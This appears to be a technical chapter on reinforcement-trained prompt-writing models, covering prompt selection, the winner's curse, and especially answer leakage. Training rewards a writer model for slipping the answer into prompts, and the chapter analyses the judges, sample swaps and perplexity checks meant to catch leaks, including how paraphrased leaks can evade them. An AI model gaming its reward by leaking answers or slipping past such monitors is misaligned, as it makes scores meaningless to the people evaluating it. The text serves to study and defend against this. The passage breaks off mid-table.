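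Both filters choose the questions once, before training. As the writer improves, its prompts may all succeed on questions that used to separate them. *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) addresses this for search methods by switching during the search to evaluation examples that distinguish between the best prompts so far. On a navigation task, this produced an instruction to update the coordinates according to the direction faced, while a search with random examples produced a vague instruction to calculate the final coordinates. That is one example, but the idea would apply equally well to a trained writer.

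### Keeping the best prompt from a run

A task-level writer's last prompt may not be its best, so PRL keeps the best one found during training. Every 100 steps, the writer samples ten extra prompts, and the evaluator tries them on a fixed set of examples.

Batorski and colleagues compared this with selecting only at the end, when the writer samples ten prompts and the program keeps the one that scores highest on the validation data. The "final prompt only" column therefore also reflects some selection.

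| Dataset | Final prompt only | Best prompt during training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.98 | 96.32 | 0.34 |
| CR (product reviews) | 92.17 | 92.83 | 0.66 |
| MR (film reviews) | 90.72 | 91.27 | 0.55 |
| SST-5 (five grades of sentiment) | 54.80 | 56.21 | 1.41 |
| AG's News (topics) | 83.84 | 84.36 | 0.52 |
| TREC (types of question) | 72.00 | 77.07 | 5.07 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 66.98 | 76.90 | 9.92 |
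| Average | 79.50 | 82.14 | 2.64 |

Two datasets account for about four-fifths of the gain. On the others, selection during training adds between 0.3 and 1.4 points. Still, without it, PRL's average would have been no higher than that of APE, a much simpler search that averaged 79.56% in the same tests.

Part of the benefit could come from having more prompts to choose from, since a run of 1,200 steps produces 120 candidates instead of ten. In a separate test on MR, however, the number sampled each time made little difference to accuracy, which was 90.92% with one prompt, 91.25% with five and 91.35% with fifteen. Drawing many prompts from an untrained model doesn't replace training. Batorski and colleagues sampled up to 100 prompts for SUBJ from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of their writer, and the best one scored well below PRL's result.

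Selection takes little compute compared with training. Testing ten prompts on 100 examples takes 1,000 short answers, or ten per training step. Selection also lets a user stop a run early and keep the best prompt so far.

**The winning score is too high.** Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the program tests each on 100 examples. Each score has a standard error of three points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 94.6% on average. This is called the *winner's curse*. In practice the prompts are all tested on the same examples, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of candidates.

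*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection inflates an instruction's score when Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The program scored four rewrites at a time on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. With 16 questions in the set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 unused questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA only 16 validation questions, its validation scores overstated the improvement by as much as 26 points.

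PRL's selection sets fall between these sizes. According to the paper's appendix, they contain 100 examples for most datasets and 30 for CR and AG's News, and are a subset of the training data, although the algorithm uses a validation set. Reusing training examples would inflate the scores further, because the writer has already adapted to them. This inflation doesn't directly affect the accuracies in the table, which are test results, but it could have led the program to keep a worse prompt.

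A prompt with an inflated score can still be a good choice, as Yang and colleagues argued for OPRO. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules, including one that picked a rewrite using half of the selection set and required it to win on the other half too. None did better over a whole run than keeping the top scorer. Larger selection sets led to better final instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that researchers who choose prompts by hand also need separate test data, because the selection biases the estimate even when no model is learning from the data.

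The test set also has to be large. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about six points, more than twice PRL's average gain from selection.

A high-scoring prompt can also contain wrong instructions. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* traces how one strong prompt for the logic task Web of Lies developed, and describes an update that added incorrect instructions but improved performance. It is therefore worth reading a selected prompt before reusing it.

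Sayana and colleagues stop training early if the evaluation reward has not improved for ten steps, then go back to the step with the highest reward. They take the ten best prompts from the prompt-writing model at that step and report their average score on the test data. Averaging reduces the influence of one lucky prompt, but the ten still come from the top of a ranking that used fewer than 50 questions per task.

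For their main results, Singhal and colleagues have the trained writer produce ten prompts, each from a different batch of the evaluator's attempts, and report the mean score without selecting a prompt. This is the fairest measure of what a user gets from asking the writer once. For evaluators that the writer had not trained with, they also report the best of the ten. With GPT-5 nano on logic puzzles, the mean gain over the baseline prompt was 1.2 points and the best gain was 8.5.

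The best prompt's score is too high because the prompt was chosen using the same test questions that produced the score. With 565 test questions, luck alone would put the best of ten equally good prompts at most about three points above their mean. The actual gap was 7.3 points, so some of the prompts really were better than others. A user with a few hundred labelled questions could get part of that gain by generating ten prompts, testing them and keeping the best. A user without labels should expect a score closer to the mean.

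### Voting when every input has its own prompt

A model that writes a separate prompt for each input can't select prompts the way PRL does once it is in use, because each prompt serves only one input and the correct answer to that input is unknown. GPS instead generates several prompts for the input, runs the evaluator with each, and selects among the answers. Batorski and Swoboda argue that relying on a single prompt is risky because any one prompt for an unfamiliar task may be poor.

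They use *Minimum Bayes Risk decoding*, an older method from machine translation. It picks the answer that agrees most, on average, with the other answers. Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be the evaluator's answers under $N$ prompts, and let $u(y_j, y_k)$ measure how well two answers agree, from 0 to 1. The method returns

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_j} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u(y_j, y_k).$$

In theory, the average should cover every answer the evaluator might give, weighted by its probability. Those probabilities are unknown, so the average over the $N$ answers serves as an estimate. The "risk" in the name is the expected disagreement, which the chosen answer minimises.

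For labels, $u$ is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, which turns the formula into a majority vote. If five prompts for a film review produce three "positive" answers and two "negative" ones, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and GPS returns "positive".

Two summaries are almost never identical, so for longer texts $u$ is the average of their ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores against each other. GPS doesn't compare a text with itself. Suppose the agreement between summaries A and B is 0.6, between A and C 0.5, and between B and C 0.2. The average agreement is then 0.55 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.35 for C, so GPS returns A without needing a reference summary.

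The measured gains are small. On SUBJ, accuracy rose from 64.62% to 65.10%, averaged over three runs. On sentence simplification, the SARI score rose from 47.25 to 48.10. The standard deviation of that score between runs was 1.11 without the method and 0.66 with it. Batorski and Swoboda report consistent improvements, including on summarising, but differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

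Voting can help much more when the answers make independent mistakes. If three answers were each correct 65% of the time, with unrelated errors, a majority vote would be correct about 72% of the time, and a vote of five such answers about 76%. The half-point gain on SUBJ suggests that the prompts mostly led the evaluator to the same mistakes. This fits the task, because SUBJ depends on dataset conventions that neither the writer nor the evaluator has seen, and rewording the question doesn't supply them.

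Voting can also work against the purpose of tailored prompts. If only one of five prompts draws attention to the detail that decides a difficult review, the correct answer is outvoted. For summaries, choosing by ROUGE agreement favours typical wording, which can raise the final score because that is also measured with ROUGE.

Batorski and Swoboda don't compare the method with a vote among several answers under a single prompt, which would need only one output from the writer. It is therefore unclear whether the different prompts contribute to the gain or whether sampling the evaluator repeatedly would do as well.

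## How a prompt-writer overfits to one observation

A prompt written for a single input can fit that input closely without harm, unless it contains the prompt-writer's own answer, which is called answer leakage. Voting among several prompts doesn't help if they all contain the same wrong answer.

### How leakage develops

Batorski and Swoboda print the message that their writer receives in GPS, with a school maths question as the observation. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. The base prompt tells the evaluator to return only the integer. The message asks the writer to improve these instructions for this observation, and nothing in it forbids solving the problem. Training can then lead to leakage in a few steps:

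1. The writer reasons before it writes, and may work out along the way that the total is 72.
2. Most of its prompts only give advice, but one happens to include the result, for example "Check that your total is 72".
3. The evaluator, which has to reply with a bare integer, copies the number.
4. The program scores the prompt on this question alone. If the other three prompts in a group of four lead to wrong answers, the leaking prompt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58.
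5. GRPO makes outputs like the leaking one more likely. The number 72 is useless for the next question, so what the writer keeps is the habit of solving the question and stating the result.

Whether this habit pays depends on which model is better at the task. Let $w$ be the probability that the writer's answer is correct, $a$ the evaluator's success rate without it, and $c$ the probability that the evaluator copies. If copying is equally likely for right and wrong answers, the expected score is

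$$c\,w + (1-c)\,a \;=\; a + c\,(w-a).$$

Leaking therefore raises the score whenever $w > a$, even if the evaluator copies only some of the time. In GPS, both models start as the same seven-billion-parameter model, but the writer can reason first, while the base prompt instructs the evaluator to give only the answer. Letting the evaluator reason nearly tripled PRL's score on GSM8K, which suggests that the gap between answering with and without reasoning can be large. A prompt that made the evaluator reason, without leaking the answer, could close the same gap, so leakage isn't inevitable.

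Leaks can also be less obvious than a stated number. Batorski and Swoboda give an example from the subjectivity task SUBJ, in which a prompt written without any safeguard against leakage contains a worked example that mirrors the sentence to be classified, with the correct label. For the film review "Slow to start, but I was sorry when it ended", the equivalent would be a sample review such as "It takes a while to get going, but I didn't want it to be over", marked positive.

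Worked examples are normally fine, and PRL's prompts improved when the writer invented some. An example modelled on the observation is different because it passes the writer's verdict to the evaluator. GPS did not train on SUBJ, so the model either picked up this habit from other tasks or had it before training.

### The writer's own answer and the reference answer

The writer in GPS never receives the correct answer, so it can only leak its own solution, which may be wrong. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) saw the same behaviour in an untrained model that wrote hints for multiple-choice questions about images. They told it not to reveal an answer, but 72 of its 1,145 hints (6.3%) clearly leaned towards one of the options, which was the model's guess and not necessarily correct.

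In other systems, the writer does receive the correct answer. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) studies requests that leave out necessary information, such as a maths problem cut down to its final question. The goal is a guideline that tells users what to include. A language model plays the user, which avoids testing every version of the guideline on people. This model receives the guideline, the incomplete request and a reference answer, and writes a full prompt. A second model, the solver, receives only that prompt. GEPA, the evolutionary search method, then revises the guideline based on the solver's results, without changing any weights.

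The reference answer stands in for what a real user would know. A worked solution to the question about Natalia contains the 48 clips and the halving, which the prompt needs, and the total, which the prompt must leave out. With GPT-4.1-mini as solver, accuracy was 1.1% on the bare questions, 90.6% with prompts written under the evolved guideline, and 96.4% on the original, complete questions. The writer also had the reference answers during the test, so Richter and colleagues call their simulation an upper bound on what users could achieve.

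When nothing limited copying, the search increasingly favoured guidelines that led the writer to reveal the answer. On incomplete programming tasks, one guideline required the key steps of the reference program, down to the starting values of variables, the loop bounds and the choice between "<" and "<=". The search overrated guidelines under which the writer happened to leak the answer, much as GRPO would reinforce an accidental leak in GPS. Richter and colleagues did not see a guideline that explicitly told the writer to copy the answer.

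### What the score measures after a leak

If the evaluator copies every time, $c$ is 1 and the formula above reduces to $w$, so the score is just the writer's accuracy. Copying can even lower the score of an evaluator that is more accurate than the writer. Suppose the writer is right 80% of the time and the evaluator copies 90% of the time. An evaluator with a 30% success rate without copying rises to 75%, but one with a 95% success rate falls to 81.5%. Batorski and Swoboda likewise found that leakage hurt larger evaluators more on difficult maths problems.

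A leaked reference answer is worse, because the score then measures neither model's ability to solve the task, and the reference won't be available when people use the system. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related problem with giving models part of a correct solution as a hint. If the solution includes the final answer and researchers reveal a random portion of it, the size of the hint is the probability that the model can copy the answer.

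Having the writer do the task alone can show how much the evaluator contributes. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write up to ten hints per maths problem for a frozen 32-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all of 128 attempts. In 128 new attempts, the larger model solved 19.0% of the problems without hints and 39.2% with the trained writer's hints. The small model, when trained to answer directly, solved only 24.7% in the same number of attempts, so the pair solved problems that the small model did not solve alone.

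With a single attempt, however, the small model solved 16.3% and the pair only 2.2%. Someone who needs one answer to such a problem would do better to ask the small model directly.

### Reading the prompt for an answer

The leak judge in GPS is a separate frozen model that receives the finished prompt and replies 1 if it contains the solution and 0 if not. In the examples in its instructions, a request to translate a sentence into French that also gives the French sentence counts as a leak, while a request to summarise a quoted paragraph does not. The judge doesn't receive the correct answer, so it can catch wrong solutions as well as right ones. It also doesn't receive the observation separately, so it can't compare the prompt with the sentence being classified, and the SUBJ leak would probably look like an ordinary worked example. Batorski and Swoboda give no error rate for the judge, only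 the results of training with it.

After training, Labiad and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as a judge to audit their writer's hints. Given one hint and the correct answer, the judge decided whether the hint stated that answer or an equivalent value. It flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. If the judge is reliable, copying stated answers can explain at most three of the 20.2 points gained over 128 attempts, even if every flagged problem was solved that way.

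The audit does not cover hints that give most of the solution but not the final answer, because the judge's instructions allow partial setups. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It trains a hint-writer that reads a reference solution, and it rejects hints that contain either the final answer or key intermediate computations. The hint "She sold 24 clips in May" would break that rule but pass the audit.

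A program can also search the text for the answer, without a judge. *Hinted Scaling Laws* has a model rewrite each solution to stop before the final answer, then searches the result for the answer string. Labiad and colleagues avoided exact matching because a short answer such as 2 often appears in a hint for unrelated reasons. Exact matching can also miss an equivalent form, such as "six dozen" for 72.

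Richter and colleagues measure overlap with the whole reference answer. They split the prompt, the request and the answer into all their strings of six consecutive characters. If $P$, $Q$ and $A$ are the resulting sets, the leakage score is

$$\lambda = \frac{|(P \cap A) \setminus Q|}{|A \setminus Q|},$$

the share of the answer's new strings that reappear in the prompt. "New" means that they are not already in the user's request. The program rejects a prompt if $\lambda$ exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 99% of complete, human-style prompts would pass. It tries up to eight prompts and falls back on the original request if all of them fail.

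This score stays low when a prompt gives only the conclusion of a long solution. The number 72, for example, is too short to contain a six-character string. The program therefore also rejects prompts that contain typical answer phrases, such as "The best option is" followed by an option. The table shows how many prompts each check rejected before any guideline had evolved.

| Task | Threshold for $\lambda$ | Rejected for overlap | Rejected for overlap or phrases |
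|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.30 | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| School maths | 0.45 | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| Medical questions | 0.40 | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Programming | 0.25 | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The phrases matter most for medical questions, where they nearly triple the number of rejections. They make no difference for programming, where the answer is a whole function.

Neither check detects a paraphrase, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge. Their published guideline for the programming tasks, evolved with the checks in place, still has the writer describe the reference program's exact algorithm, including its loops, conditions and early returns. With the resulting prompts, the solver passed the tests on 87.6% of tasks, compared with 77.0% for the benchmark's own complete descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in those descriptions. One task, for example, requires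 a function to return Python's "None" for an empty string, which nobody could guess. Those gaps are a real problem, but a full description of the algorithm also gives away much of the solution.

### Trying to recover the answer

A stricter test is to give the prompt to another model and see how much of the answer it can recover. Richter and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to reconstruct the reference answer from the incomplete request and the generated prompt, then used ROUGE-L to measure how much the two answers overlapped. Answers were no easier to recover than from the original, complete questions on the three question-answering tasks, but they were easier to recover on the programming tasks. The comparison with complete questions is necessary because a capable model may recover the answer by solving the problem, even if the prompt doesn't leak it. They considered the test too expensive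 to run throughout the search.

Hou and colleagues avoid that confusion by withholding the question. Their system, Test-Time Hinting, trains a four-billion-parameter writer to produce one to three short hints for a larger model that answers questions about images. At least one hint must contrast two plausible alternatives. The hints raised accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, from 78.25% to 84.28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and from 82.88% to 90.57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

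Leakage was a risk because the writer first learned from hints written by GPT-5, which had seen the correct answers. During that stage, an editor model required changes to 8.4% of first drafts, and the program discarded the 2.6% of hints that still broke the rules at the end. These figures cover all the rules for hints, including the style rules.

Hou and colleagues then audited the trained writer in two ways. They read 100 of its hints alongside the questions and options and found none that revealed the answer. That rules out frequent leaks, although a writer that leaked the answer in 3% of cases would still produce 100 hints with no leaks about one time in 20.

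Small text classifiers were also trained to choose the correct option out of four without the image or the question. Given only the options, they were right 24.6% to 27.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Given the hint as well, they were right 22.4% to 30.5% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The highest figure has a confidence interval from 22.9% to 37.3%, so a moderate leak remains possible.

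The published hints are another reason for caution, because in all three published examples the correct option is one of the first two alternatives that the hint contrasts. In one example, the question is who three people in a fire department's vehicle are, and the correct option is "visitors". The hint contrasts firefighters with visitors and suggests checking for uniforms or casual summer clothes. A reader who noticed this pattern could pick one of the two alternatives and be right half the time.

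Hou and colleagues chose these examples to show successful corrections, so the examples may not be typical. But the classifiers may also have been too weak to use the contrast. Training them on hints that explicitly state the answer would show whether they can detect a leak at all, but Hou and colleagues report no such control.

### When guidance is part of the answer

Writing tasks often have no single answer to look for. One GPS prompt is for summarising a short chat in which Mr. Williams invites Ms. Blair for coffee. She replies that she thought he would never ask, and they settle on a place near the square at 2 p.m. The prompt lists four details to include in a concise summary: the invitation, her enthusiasm, their discussion of a specific coffee place, and their agreement on a time.

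This is partly guidance. The evaluator still has to write the summary, and the list doesn't contain the time or the location. But choosing what matters is a large part of summarising, and the prompt-writer has already done that. Someone who had read only the prompt could write "Mr. Williams invites Ms. Blair for coffee, and she gladly agrees to meet him", which is a passable summary of the conversation. The first two details on the list could go straight into a summary, while the last two are mostly guidance on what to look for. Another GPS prompt, for simplifying a sentence about the Kindle 2 e-reader, is closer to guidance because it lists features to mention, such as battery life and size, without giving the figures.

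In GPS, summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 40.03 when the writer could read each conversation, compared with 36.88 for a version that wrote its prompts from the base prompt alone. Batorski and Swoboda credit prompts that adapt to the topic and style of the text, but the score could also rise because the writer picks out the content. These scores can't separate the two explanations, though running the evaluator with the prompt but without the conversation would help. If those summaries scored almost as well as the normal ones, the writer would be supplying most of the content.

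This division of labour may not matter to a user who only wants good summaries, but the system should at least produce better summaries than the writer would alone. If the goal is to measure what the evaluator can do, the prompt should leave the evaluator to interpret the text. In the coffee example, the prompt could include the questions of who is meeting, where and when, but not the answers.

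## Swapping in other examples and penalising leaked answers

GPS reduces the reward for leaking answers in two ways. It scores some prompts on other examples of the task, where a leaked answer usually doesn't help, and it subtracts a point when a separate model finds the solution in the prompt. Both methods change only the training reward. After training, the writer reads one observation and writes prompts for it, and nothing checks those prompts for leaks.

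### The sample swap

Batorski and Swoboda call the first method sample-based regularization. Their pseudocode handles each prompt as follows:

1. The writer reads the base prompt and an observation $x$, and writes a prompt $p$.
2. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is at least $s$, the swap probability, the evaluator answers $x$ under $p$, and its score becomes the reward.
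4. If the number is below $s$, the program picks a random set of examples of the same task from the training data. The evaluator answers each one under $p$, and the reward is the sum of the scores.

The draw happens after the writer has finished, so the writer can't tailor its prompt to whether there will be a swap. Suppose it has read the question about Natalia's clips and written "Check that your total is 72". That line can earn the point for a correct answer if there is no swap. If there is one, the evaluator receives the same line with a different question, such as one about the price of apples, where it doesn't help and does harm if the evaluator copies the number.

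### When leaking stops paying

Let $q_x(p)$ be the expected score of prompt $p$ on its own observation, and let $q_o(p)$ be its average expected score on other examples. If the program averages the scores after a swap, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(p)] = (1-s)\,q_x(p) + s\,q_o(p).$$

Now compare a leaking prompt $L$ with a general prompt $G$. Let $a = q_x(L) - q_x(G)$ be what the leak gains on the observation, and let $b = q_o(G) - q_o(L)$ be what it loses elsewhere. The difference in expected reward is

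$$\mathbb{E}[R(L)] - \mathbb{E}[R(G)] = (1-s)\,a - s\,b,$$

which is negative once

$$s > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The pseudocode sums the scores instead of averaging them, so with $n$ examples the loss after a swap is $nb$ instead of $b$, and the break-even point falls to $a/(a+nb)$.

Suppose the leaking prompt scores 1.0 on its own observation and 0.2 on other examples, while the general prompt scores 0.7 and 0.6 (these scores are invented). Then $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.4, so the break-even point is $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ with averaging and $0.3/4.3 \approx 0.07$ with ten summed scores. The table shows the expected rewards.

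| Swap probability | Leaking, averaged | General, averaged | Leaking, summed | General, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.50 | 3.35 |

At a swap probability of 0.1, which Batorski and Swoboda use in most of their experiments, leaking answers still raises the expected reward if the scores are averaged but not if they are summed. This assumes ten examples per swap. The paper doesn't give the number, so ten is a guess based on a related experiment in which they score each prompt on ten observations.

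The derivation does not assume that $L$ contains an answer, so it applies to any prompt that does better on its own observation and worse on others, including one with good advice for a single input. For the review "Slow to start, but I was sorry when it ended", an instruction to give more weight to the second half is legitimate tailoring, but a swap penalises it if it misleads the evaluator on other reviews.

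The swap also can't remove a leak that does no harm on other examples. The published SUBJ leak is a worked example that repeats the observation word for word. Given any other sentence, the evaluator would see ordinary instructions and one labelled example, so $b$ is close to zero and the break-even point is close to 1. But the prompt that Batorski and Swoboda print from a regularised writer for the same sentence has no example. Regularisation seems to have worked in that case, perhaps because leaks did more harm on the maths and multiple-choice questions used in training.

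### One draw for each prompt or one for the group

GRPO compares the prompts in a group with each other, so it matters whether they are all scored on the same examples. Read literally, the pseudocode draws examples separately for each prompt. The README in Batorski and Swoboda's code repository lists one script for training with swaps and another for training with the judge, but doesn't describe how the examples are drawn.

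With a separate draw for each prompt and a swap probability of 0.1, about 34% of groups of four contain both swapped and unswapped prompts. Suppose three prompts in such a group keep their observation and each earns 1 for a correct answer, while the program tests the fourth on ten other examples and adds up the scores. The fourth prompt's advantage is 1.73 whether it gets six right or two, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the other three are tied. If the program averages the scores instead, the advantage is −1.73 whether the average is 0.6 or 0.2. With either summing or averaging, the update mostly reflects which prompt the program happened to swap.

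These errors add noise and waste much of what the writer could have learned from the swap, but they don't consistently favour either leaking prompts or general ones, because the draw doesn't depend on a prompt's content. The break-even of 0.07 is also unreliable here, since it relies on a reward of 6 counting three times as much as a reward of 2.

If the program instead draws the other examples once and gives the same ones to every prompt in the group, the comparison is fair. Summing the scores and averaging them then produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, explains that users can turn this division off, and that the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. Summing ten scores would then make the update ten times as large as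 averaging them would.

Dividing by the standard deviation also moves the break-even point. In a group with one leaking prompt and one general prompt from the illustration, the two tie on the observation 70% of the time, which produces no update, and the leaking prompt wins the other 30%. On ten other examples, the general prompt wins about 96% of the time and loses about 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win in a group of two count the same, whatever the margin, so the break-even swap probability $s$ satisfies $0.3\,(1-s) = 0.94\,s$, or $s \approx 0.24$. With a single other example, it would be 0.43 again. Larger groups would give other values, but testing on several examples generally lets a smaller swap probability offset the leaking prompt's advantage.

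Those extra examples require more evaluator answers. With $n$ examples per swap, a prompt needs $(1-s) + sn$ answers on average, which is 1.9 for $s = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, and 5.5 for $s = 0.5$. Batorski and Swoboda didn't test it, but a program could also avoid the draw by testing every prompt on both its observation and one other example, and weighting the two scores by $1-s$ and $s$. This has the same expected reward as the averaged swap, takes two answers per prompt and never produces a mixed group.

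RLPE limits the gain from leaking one answer to 0.1, because its reward is the accuracy on all ten questions that the writer has read. Singhal and colleagues chose ten because it gives a reasonably reliable score and keeps the method usable with little data. A prompt that listed all ten answers would still earn a perfect reward, but the trained writer's large gains on unseen logic puzzles suggest that it didn't come to rely on such lists. Prompt-MII scores instructions on 20 examples that the writer hasn't seen, which is equivalent to a swap probability of 1.

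### The leak judge

In the second method, the evaluator always answers the original observation. The program then sends the prompt to the leak judge and subtracts 1 from the reward if the judge finds the solution in the prompt.

Whether that penalty is enough to discourage leaking depends on how many points a correct answer earns. Suppose four prompts for a maths question all earn one point for a valid answer, but only a leaking prompt earns another point for a correct answer. The rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The penalty lowers the 2 to 1, so all four prompts tie and the update neither encourages nor discourages the leak. If one of the other prompts also leads to the correct answer, the rewards become 1 for the leaking prompt and 2, 1 and 1 for the others. The leaking prompt then gets an advantage of −0.58, and the prompt that succeeds without leaking gets 1.73.

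The penalty is too small on programming tasks, where a correct function earns two points. A prompt that contains the finished program still earns one point after the judge flags it, while a leak-free prompt that leads to a failed program earns zero. If three leak-free prompts fail, the flagged prompt gets an advantage of 1.73. A safer rule would give every leaking prompt a fixed reward below that of a wrong answer, as RLPE does for malformed output, although false alarms would then do more harm.

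The penalty also has no effect if the judge flags every prompt in a group, because the advantages then stay the same. It therefore works best when applied from the start of training, before the model regularly leaks answers.

**How often the judge may be wrong.** Let $d$ be the share of leaking prompts that the judge flags, and let $f$ be the share of clean prompts that it flags by mistake. If a correct answer is worth one point, leaking lowers the expected reward when

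$$d - f > a.$$

With the invented gain of 0.3, a judge that catches half of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts is good enough on average. But that average changes during training, which makes higher-reward prompts more likely, including leaks that the judge misses. As the obvious leaks disappear, more of the remaining ones are the kind the judge can't detect, so $d$ can fall towards zero even though the judge hasn't changed.

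False alarms can also affect what the writer learns. One GPS prompt for sorting news stories ends with a sample headline about a basketball game and the correct label, "Sports". A judge that is given only the prompt could mistake the sample for the actual question and its answer. If this happened often, the writer would learn to avoid worked examples, even though they improved PRL's prompts.

Giving the judge the correct answer would probably reduce both kinds of error. Labiad and colleagues did this when they audited their trained writer's hints. Such a judge can miss a wrong answer in a prompt, but this matters less in training because copying a wrong answer usually earns the evaluator no reward.

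### Checking for leaks with probabilities

A judge can also measure how much easier the prompt has made it to guess the answer. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a four-billion-parameter writer called ReQueR, which rewrites each question for a frozen model. The program subtracts 1 from the reward if

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x')} > 5,$$

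where $x$ is the original question, $x'$ is the rewritten one and $y^*$ is the correct answer. PPL is the perplexity under a judge model. For an answer of one token, a ratio of 5 means that its probability has increased fivefold, for example from 2% to 10%.

The check takes a single pass through the judge model, without generating any text. It can also detect paraphrased answers. For a question about how many real roots a polynomial has, where the answer was 7, three paraphrased leaks all had ratios well above 5. Rewording "What is 1+1?" without giving the answer produced a ratio of only 1.17, because the answer was already easy to predict.

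The same property limits the check on questions with few possible answers. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the perplexity of the answer before the rewrite. If the judge model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, the perplexity starts at 4, so the ratio stays under the threshold of 5 even if the prompt states the answer. For film reviews with two equally likely labels, the ratio can't exceed 2. ReQueR's reinforcement learning used maths problems, many of which have less predictable answers, but three of the six datasets in GPS are multiple choice.

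A rewrite that doesn't leak the answer can also exceed the threshold. For example, one of ReQueR's rewrites turns a word problem about imaginary creatures into two equations. If that makes the problem much easier for the judge model to solve, the probability of the right answer could rise steeply. Zhou and colleagues found similar accuracy with thresholds from 2 to 7, so these false positives don't seem to have hurt accuracy much on their tasks.

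They also trained a writer without the penalty, and accuracy was 0.62 to 2.15 points lower across two maths benchmarks and three evaluators. During training, validation accuracy rose quickly at first and then declined, which they attribute to leaking. Without a penalty, an early jump in accuracy can therefore be a sign that the writer is leaking answers.

### Results with swaps, the judge and hidden observations

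Batorski and Swoboda trained versions of GPS with different safeguards and tested them on tasks left out of training. The scores are accuracy for SUBJ, SARI for sentence simplification and ROUGE-1 for summarisation, each followed by its standard deviation across runs.

| Training method | Subjectivity | Simplification | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, $s = 0.1$ | 65.10 ± 0.28 | 48.10 ± 0.66 | 40.03 ± 0.11 |
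| Swap, $s = 0.2$ | 62.55 ± 1.31 | 46.42 ± 1.74 | **40.12** ± 0.58 |
| Swap, $s = 0.5$ | 66.00 ± 2.25 | 48.84 ± 0.50 | 39.85 ± 1.99 |
| Judge | 64.20 ± 2.25 | **52.09** ± 0.22 | 38.08 ± 0.74 |
| Judge and swap, $s = 0.2$ | 62.95 ± 2.35 | 49.33 ± 0.01 | 38.26 ± 0.61 |
| No observation | **70.40** ± 1.47 | 44.11 ± 1.93 | 36.88 ± 0.78 |

No setting is best on every task. The judge is best for simplification by almost three points, but for summarising it scores about two points lower than all three versions that use only swaps. The results don't show why the order reverses.

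The swap probability has no clear effect on scores. On SUBJ and simplification, scores fall when it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and are highest at 0.5. On summarising, the scores for all three values are within 0.3 points. The main argument for 0.1 is that results vary little between runs on all three tasks, whereas at 0.5 the standard deviation is about two points on two of them. Batorski and Swoboda also find no setting clearly best, but consider 0.1 and the judge good overall choices.

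The judge combined with a swap probability of 0.2 always scored between the judge alone and swapping alone. This is some evidence against using both by default, although the combination was tested only at 0.2, which was the weakest of the three swap probabilities on two tasks.

Hiding the observation worked best on SUBJ. In this version, the writer reads only the base prompt, and the program scores the writer's prompt on ten observations from the task. This version scored 70.40%, compared with 65.10% for a swap probability of 0.1. Batorski and Swoboda suggest that a single good prompt may be enough for classification tasks with broad categories. The same version did worst on simplification and summarising, which supports showing the writer the text in those tasks.

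Every version in the table that shows the observation also uses a safeguard, so we can't tell from the table whether swaps or the judge improved results on these three tasks. The choice of model can matter as much as the safeguard. When Batorski and Swoboda trained with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Qwen, keeping the swap probability at 0.1, the simplification score rose from 48.10 to 52.04, almost the same as the judge's result with Qwen, but accuracy on SUBJ fell to 60.90%.

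In a comparison on more datasets, the judge did slightly better at classification, averaging 78.61% over seven datasets, compared with 77.83% for a swap probability of 0.1. The judge was ahead on five of the seven, but most of the difference in the averages comes from TREC, where it scored 72.80% and swapping scored 68.20%. Swapping did better on GSM8K, scoring 87.55% to the judge's 84.45%. GPS had trained on other GSM8K questions, so this result is for a familiar task.

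### Larger evaluators expose the leaks

The clearest evidence for regularisation comes from DeepMath, a collection of difficult maths problems. Batorski and Swoboda trained the writer on some of these problems and tested prompts on 2,000 others. They ran the prompts with the seven-billion-parameter evaluator used in training and with two larger models from the same family. The table gives the accuracy under the base prompt and the gain in points from each trained writer.

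| Evaluator size | Base prompt | Swap, $s = 0.1$ | Judge | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
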